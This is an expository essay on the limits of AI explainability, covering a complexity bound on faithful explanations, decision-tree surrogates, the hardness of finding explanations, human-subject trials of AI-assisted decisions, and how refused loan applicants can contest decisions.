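log perplexity + explanation length ≥ complexity of the output given the input

apart from a small logarithmic term and a constant.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the right output. A computer can use the explanation to calculate the probability the system assigns to each output, and a standard coding scheme then gives likely outputs short codes. An output with a probability of 1/8 needs a code of about 3 bits, the same as its log perplexity. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together form a program that produces the output. The output's complexity is the length of the shortest such program, so the explanation and the code together must be at least about that long.

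### A worked example

Take an invented task whose outputs have an average complexity of 5,000,000 bits. A 40-page explanation with 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character is 960,000 bits long. (Suzuki and Wang count 7 bits for a plain English character, which would make it 840,000.) Leaving out the constant, the inequality gives

log perplexity ≥ 5,000,000 − 960,000 = 4,040,000 bits

The logarithmic term lowers this by only about 40 bits.

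Whether 4,040,000 bits is a bad result depends on how predictable the correct outputs are. If the input fully determines the output, a perfect system would have a log perplexity of 0, so any system that 40 pages can fully describe performs very badly. But suppose 4,500,000 of the 5,000,000 bits are due to chance. Even a perfect system would then have a log perplexity of 4,500,000, and the theorem would require an explanation of only 500,000 bits, or about 21 pages.

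Suzuki and Wang anticipate this objection. They prove that the gap between complexity and chance can be arbitrarily large, with the example of a task whose right output is always the same very complex string. This shows that the theorem can matter, but not how much it matters for a real task. It matters most where the right outputs are both complex and predictable, as when a language model answers factual questions.

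We can't determine whether a short explanation can be fully faithful by measuring the complexity of a real task, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. A compression program can only show that the output's complexity is at most a certain size. Suzuki and Wang argue from history that a short program that writes text well probably does not exist, because computers wrote badly until developers built very large models. Their argument is plausible but not a proof.

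The constant can also be large, because it includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation. An interpreter of 625 kilobytes, which is small for modern software, would cancel the 5,000,000 bits in the example. Human readers also already know a great deal, so a word like "mortgage" can replace a page of definitions. The theorem therefore constrains explanations only when the task is complex compared with what the reader already knows.

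### Loan decisions and longer outputs

An output's complexity cannot be much greater than its length, since a program can contain the output and print it. A single yes-or-no loan decision is about one bit long, so the theorem places no real limit on how short a faithful explanation of one refusal can be.

A one-page answer from a chatbot requires at most about a page of explanation, which anyone who can read the answer can also read.

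The requirement grows if the explanation has to cover the system's answers to many inputs. The theorem can be applied to this case by treating a batch of questions as a single input and all the answers as a single output. The table shows the most the theorem could then require, again leaving out the constant and assuming 24,000 bits a page.

| What the explanation covers | Greatest length the theorem could require |
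|---|---|
| One yes-or-no decision | About 1 bit |
| One answer of a page | 24,000 bits, or 1 page |
| A million yes-or-no decisions | 1,000,000 bits, or about 42 pages |
| A million factual answers, each with 20 bits that the question does not supply | 20,000,000 bits, or about 833 pages |

The last row shows why a full explanation of a large language model has to be long. If the model reliably answers a million unrelated questions, a complete account of its behaviour has to contain the answers.

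A credit model could also need a long explanation if the bank wanted to explain the calculation as well as the decision. Suzuki and Wang point out that their theorem covers this case if the numbers inside the network count as part of the output. The output is then more than one bit, and a complete explanation of a single refusal might have to include a great many numbers.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the shortest program for a model must differ from the model on at least one input, even if the model only answers yes or no. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a shorter explanation that always matched the model would itself be a shorter program for it. Rudin makes a similar argument against separate explanations of black boxes. But the explanation might differ on only one input, and that input might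 never occur in practice. The shortest program may also be much shorter than the network's list of parameters, so an explanation much shorter than that list could still be fully faithful.

Rao concludes that some proposed regulations implicitly demand the impossible. A rule would do so if it required a simple explanation to match a complex model in every case. European data protection law and US lending law require only a true account of how the lender reached one decision.

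### Reading an explanation part by part

Length is a reasonable measure for ruling out extreme cases, such as a list of a network's billions of parameters, but a poorer one for book-length explanations. The 40-page explanation would take less than two hours to read at 238 words a minute, the speed Suzuki and Wang use. An explanation of the full 5,000,000 bits would fill about 208 pages, which many people could read, and nobody needs to read all of a reference book to use it.

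Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it is regular, like the million repetitions of "01". They reply that a regular explanation would have a much shorter equivalent, which the theorem also rules out. Their reply is correct, but a dictionary is long and irregular and still easy to use, because a reader can look up one entry at a time.

Their theorem partly covers this case, since it applies to an explanation of the system's behaviour on a single input. If the right output for that input is complex and predictable, the part of the explanation that deals with it must be long, but that part can be short if the output is a loan decision.

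A decision tree shows how a short explanation can be fully faithful. Each answer to a question about an applicant leads to either another question or a decision. *ReasonX* (2026) treats an applicant's path through the tree as the explanation of the decision. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints could fill thousands of pages, but a loan officer could check any one decision by following 20 questions.

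Other questions require a search of the whole tree. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proves that some natural ones are NP-hard even for decision trees, which means that the time any known method needs to answer every case grows enormously as trees get larger. Its example is about approvals that would still stand if any single input changed. An auditor may need to ask questions like this, so an explanation that works well for applicants may still be hard to audit.

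### Decision trees as stand-ins

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a small decision tree can replace a complex yes-or-no model. It proves that, for any model and any simple set of permitted questions, there are only three possibilities. The paper illustrates them with a circle, which could represent the region where a model approves loans on a chart of income against debts.

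- If the tree may ask only about debts, it cannot tell apart two people with equal debts and different incomes. For some groups of applicants, no tree comes close to the model.
- If each question may draw any straight line across the chart, a tree can match the model as closely as anyone wants. But the number of questions may have no limit, because applicants may cluster ever closer to the edge of the circle.
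- If no applicant falls within a narrow band just outside the circle, a polygon can separate approvals from refusals. A tree with a fixed number of questions is then enough, however accurate it has to be and whoever applies.

No case falls between these groups, such as one where the tree must grow slowly but predictably as the required accuracy rises. A bank whose model belongs to the third group could have a stand-in tree of limited depth, although it might still be too deep for a person to follow. Bressan and colleagues do not address how hard it would be to find that tree.

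Exact copies exist for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any set of boosted trees into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer. Such a tree is completely faithful, but it can be too large to read. *LIMEtree* (2020) calculates how many endpoints are enough to guarantee a perfect match for *d* yes-or-no inputs:

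endpoints = 2^d

That is 1,024 for 10 inputs and about a billion for 30. Many models need far fewer, but a bank cannot assume in advance that its model will.

A perfect score on past cases is much easier to achieve. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) notes that for any model and any finite set of data, some decision tree matches the model on all of it, if necessary by memorising the data. A bank could therefore truthfully report that its stand-in agreed with the network on every past application, and the stand-in could still be wrong about the next applicant.

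### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a short, correct explanation exists, a computer may be unable to find it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarises results on two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. For example, a lender might say, "With two missed payments and debts above half your income, we would have refused you regardless of everything else." A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed, as in a counterfactual explanation.

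| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Harder still |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | Efficient methods exist | NP-hard |

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for a neural network with *n* inputs, it is hard even to find a sufficient reason guaranteed to be no more than roughly √n times as long as the shortest. With 10,000 inputs, that limit is about 100 times the shortest length.

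These results describe the worst case as the number of inputs grows. For a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a bank could find the smallest sufficient reason by trying every possibility, which would take at most 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) runs and is feasible for a fast model. With 60 inputs, the same search would take about 4 × 10²⁸ runs, so the bank would need a better method or would have to accept a reason that might be longer than necessary.

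### What partial explanations can still offer

Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. However, they note that if a less accurate system is acceptable, an organisation can use a simple model instead, and a readable explanation of that model can be completely faithful.

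Their advice is sound for large language models, as long as readers don't take "incomplete" to mean "wrong". The sentence about missed payments and debts leaves out almost everything about the model, but it can still be entirely true. The theorem does not excuse a bank for giving a false reason, or for omitting a principal reason from a US refusal notice, since four reasons fit easily on a page.

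Choosing which parts to explain creates a different problem, because one refusal can have several sufficient reasons. Suppose the applicant's postcode alone would also have guaranteed a refusal. The bank could truthfully cite the missed payments and debts without mentioning the postcode.

Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, show that a decision tree used as a stand-in for a system can hide discrimination. They consider a system that refuses every member of one group, although the group is otherwise the same as everyone else. The system's operator can push the question about group membership, which would normally appear near the top of the tree, down as many levels as they like. An auditor who read only the first few levels would then miss the discrimination. A regulator could reduce this risk by deciding for itself what to check, for example by requiring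 the bank to test whether the postcode affects decisions.

Nobody has established how much a short explanation must leave out. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a trade-off between closeness and coverage, in which a simple stand-in can match a model closely if it covers only a small region, such as applicants with similar incomes and debts. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave measuring anything less to future work. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers partial explanations, but only those that divide a score among the inputs. A more useful result for regulators would relate an explanation's length to the share of an applicant's or auditor's questions it answers correctly.

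## Whether explanations help people oversee and contest decisions

A loan officer could read a short, true explanation of an AI system's recommendation and still approve a wrongful refusal. But Phillips and colleagues end their NIST report on the four principles of explanation by stating that meaningful and accurate explanations enable people to adapt their behaviour or appeal decisions. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on thousands of people.

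Studies of explanations measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people understand a model well enough to predict its answers, whether they trust it, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they succeed in overturning wrong decisions. An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Even a measured improvement in decisions can be misleading. When people receive AI advice and make the final choice themselves,

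accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where *p* is how often the AI is right, *a* is how often people follow it when it is right, and *r* is how often they correct it when it is wrong. Suppose there are two options, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow the AI whatever it recommends. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 points, although people now catch fewer of its errors. Oversight depends on *r*.

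### Older experiments

The best-known experiments are several years old. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online workers in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

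People who saw the two-fact model's formula were the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, although most would have done better by copying the model.

Seeing the formula also made one serious error harder to catch. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not.

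Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also did better at correcting errors in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model. These results are a reason not to assume that a readable model is enough for good oversight, but a bank using a scorecard could flag unusual cases and have staff make their own estimates first.

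*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested explanations of individual answers. Crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group.

On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy without help, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations brought no significant gain on this task or the others. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer led people to make better decisions when the AI was right and worse ones when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not solve the problem.

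Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result on a common scale:

g = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

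How well people did with AI depended much more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone than on whether the AI's answers came with explanations. In one experiment, people with AI identified 90% of birds correctly, against 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people with AI scored 69%, against 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a bank might improve oversight more by choosing experienced loan officers than by giving them explanations.

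### Trials with explanations written by language models

Language models can now explain a recommendation in fluent prose, which might be easier to use than highlighted words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either on its own or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

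None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but better writing alone seems unlikely to help, since the more persuasive versions brought no improvement.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that exactly six of the ten answers were right.

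| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations scored above 60%, which is what they would have scored by always copying the AI. They also corrected more of the AI's errors than the other groups did. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group missed more than half of the errors.

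Explanations made people more confident but no more accurate on visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, either written or a heatmap. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

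The difference may arise because LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs to check an argument. A loan decision is more like predicting whether a student will pass. The loan officer can judge whether an explanation sounds sensible, but cannot tell from it whether the applicant would repay.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, a barely statistically significant result. If 60% of decisions were correct without explanations, about 63.5% would be correct with them. The gain did not come from people catching more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people overruled it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

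Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their earlier work with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, people's improvement over working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

That is a reason to keep testing explanations, but weak evidence that they caused the improvement. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the team tested many factors without correcting for the chance that some would appear to matter by luck. People could also gain more over working alone by following a good AI more often. AI agents did nearly all of the reviewing, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as small.

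Readers may be least careful when they already agree with the AI. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in a model's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios. People who agreed with the model's verdict often missed the flaws and kept trusting the model. A loan officer already inclined to refuse an application might likewise miss flaws in an agent's reasoning.

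Other kinds of information may help more than a written argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could increase people's reliance on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, on tables of personal data and on short biographies. Showing people similar examples improved their performance, but highlighting the important inputs did not. This gives some support to Arya and colleagues' suggestion that banks show loan officers similar past applicants, although the participants were not experts.

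### Understanding a result and understanding how it arose

Broniatowski based his distinction between interpretation and explanation on psychological theory. He and his colleagues had also tested the distinction in a small study, *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). They recruited 86 people to try software that builds predictive models automatically, and 43 of them completed at least one test and a long survey about the experience.

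The team then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of survey questions that people tend to answer alike. Questions about making sense of the results formed one group, and questions about how the software had produced them formed another. People who felt they understood the results were somewhat more likely to feel they understood the process. People who scored higher on tests of numeracy and careful thinking reported making better sense of the results, but no personal trait predicted whether they felt they knew how the software had produced them.

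This supports NIST's decision to define "explainable" and "interpretable" separately, because a screen that improves one kind of understanding may not improve the other. But 43 people is a small sample for an analysis of 39 combined survey items, and the survey recorded how well people felt they understood without checking whether they were right.

Understanding a model better does not necessarily change people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP's numbers into a short story. General users found the story more convincing than the numbers alone in 93% of cases and scored much better on questions about the explained model's reasoning, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. That may be reasonable, since someone can understand a model's reasons and still reject them, but it means a bank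 cannot use a test of understanding to show that its staff make better decisions.

### Contesting a decision

None of these trials followed a refused applicant through an appeal. Participants made decisions about apartments, reviews, puzzles or strangers, and had nothing personal to lose. The claim that explanations help people contest decisions is therefore supported mainly by argument.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two things an applicant might want. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different result next time, for example by paying off a debt. Contesting means showing that the decision was wrong or unfair. The paper argues that counterfactual explanations and LIME are of limited use for contesting a decision.

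The invented case of the carpenter shows why. The bank's agent looked up the wrong company and concluded that the carpenter's employer had closed. The bank might truthfully give the carpenter a counterfactual explanation: "We would have approved the loan if we had been able to confirm your employment." This identifies employment as the issue, and the carpenter could send in a payslip. But it does not reveal that the bank confused two companies, so the carpenter might look for a new job instead of asking for a correction. With the register entry the agent relied on, the carpenter could spot the mistake immediately.

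Access to evidence is also central to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which classifies the ways attempts to contest a decision fail. A person may receive no reason at all, or a reason without the evidence needed to challenge it. Even with both, the person needs somewhere to appeal, clear standards for judging the appeal, and a remedy if it succeeds. *Beyond Explanation* argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the failure to give reasons and paid far less attention to the other failures.

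CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, was given a reason but no evidence for it. Making the reason easier to read would not have helped her, and signs that it was false emerged only in court.

Even a true reason may be hard to use. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the combination of statistical literacy and subject knowledge needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly. This objection applies more strongly to a list of SHAP values than to a sentence about missed payments.

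Whether applicants can act on counterfactual reasons is just as uncertain. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough may have no way to earn it. Paying off a debt may take a year, and the bank may have changed its model by then. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped observers predict a model's later decisions, but the observers were AI models, so the experiment does not show that applicants could do the same.

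Researchers could test contesting directly. They could give volunteers invented loan files, some with planted errors such as a wrong employer, and randomly vary the refusal letter. One group would receive only the main reasons, another a counterfactual as well, and another the reasons together with the data the bank had used. Loan officers who did not know which files contained errors would decide the appeals. The main result would be

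correction rate = wrongful refusals overturned ÷ all wrongful refusals

The researchers would also have to count how many correct refusals the appeals overturned, since a persuasive letter might help people win appeals they should lose. A trial like this would leave out the effort and worry of a real appeal, but it would test the claim that NIST and the courts rely on.

### Whether machines should have to meet a higher standard

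People also give reasons for the important decisions they make. Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research to see how well people meet the four principles NIST proposed for AI, and concluded that people have "only limited ability" to meet them.

- **Explanation.** People can readily give reasons, but putting a judgement into words can make it worse. As experts gain experience, more of their thinking becomes automatic and harder to describe.
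- **Meaningful.** Jurors misunderstand many of the explanations that forensic scientists give in court. One extensive study found most types misleading or prone to confusion.
- **Explanation accuracy.** People often invent reasons without realising it. In experiments on "choice blindness", they explained choices they had never made.
- **Knowledge limits.** People are poor at estimating their ability compared with others. They do better at judging whether a particular answer was right, though their insight can be weak.

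The findings on accuracy closely resemble those on language models. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply and altered its internal state to match, the model accepted the word as its own choice, much as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

Phillips and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether machines should meet a much higher standard than humans or only match them. They do not take a side, and offer human performance as a baseline.

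The argument for equal standards is that a stricter rule for machines could leave applicants with a worse decision-maker. If a loan officer makes more mistakes than a model and gives reasons that are no more faithful, banning the model for its poor explanations would not protect applicants. The research also weakens the case for the usual alternative, asking a person to decide again, because that person's reasons may be just as unfaithful.

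But a model's errors can spread much further than a person's. A biased loan officer affects one caseload, while a bank may use the same model for every applicant, and other banks may use it too. People also face checks that a model doesn't. An appeal panel can question a loan officer, and the bank can fire the officer for lying. Courts and employers keep records and allow appeals partly because people explain their decisions poorly, so that weakness hardly justifies dropping those protections for machines.

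Machines are also easier to check than people. A bank can run a model a thousand times with one fact changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier file. Requiring this test holds machines to a higher standard in one sense, but it takes little effort and could expose discrimination that no interview would reveal.

It seems fair to give every applicant the same right to a true reason for a decision, and to require more proof of that reason where proof is easier to get. US lending law already gives loan applicants this right, because a refusal notice must state the real reasons whether a person or a program made the decision. A bank that uses a model should also have to test those reasons by changing the model's inputs to see whether the decision changes. It would make little sense to excuse the bank because its loan officers could not test their own decisions this way.

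### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence that explanations are useful is strongest for developers. LIME showed that a program relied on the word "Posting", and labels from a sparse autoencoder revealed a fault in Google DeepMind's test data. These are individual successes, not controlled trials, but in both cases the developers could confirm the fault by looking at the data.

The evidence does not support relying on explanations to protect loan officers from wrong advice. An explanation may help when the officer can check each claim, as with the LSAT questions, so an agent's explanation should link every statement to its source document. Officers should also record their own view before they see the recommendation, and the system should flag unusual applications. A bank can test whether this works by planting known errors in test files and comparing how many its officers catch with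 and without the explanations.

Applicants can hardly challenge a bank's refusal without knowing what it was based on. No trial has yet shown how often giving reasons leads to a corrected decision, or which kind of reason works best. Until one does, the most sensible refusal letter would give the main reasons and the facts the bank relied on, and name someone with the authority to change the decision.

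Auditors and regulators need explanations written for a reader less, because they can demand access to the model and test it themselves. They can check a bank's explanations by changing the model's inputs and seeing how the output changes.
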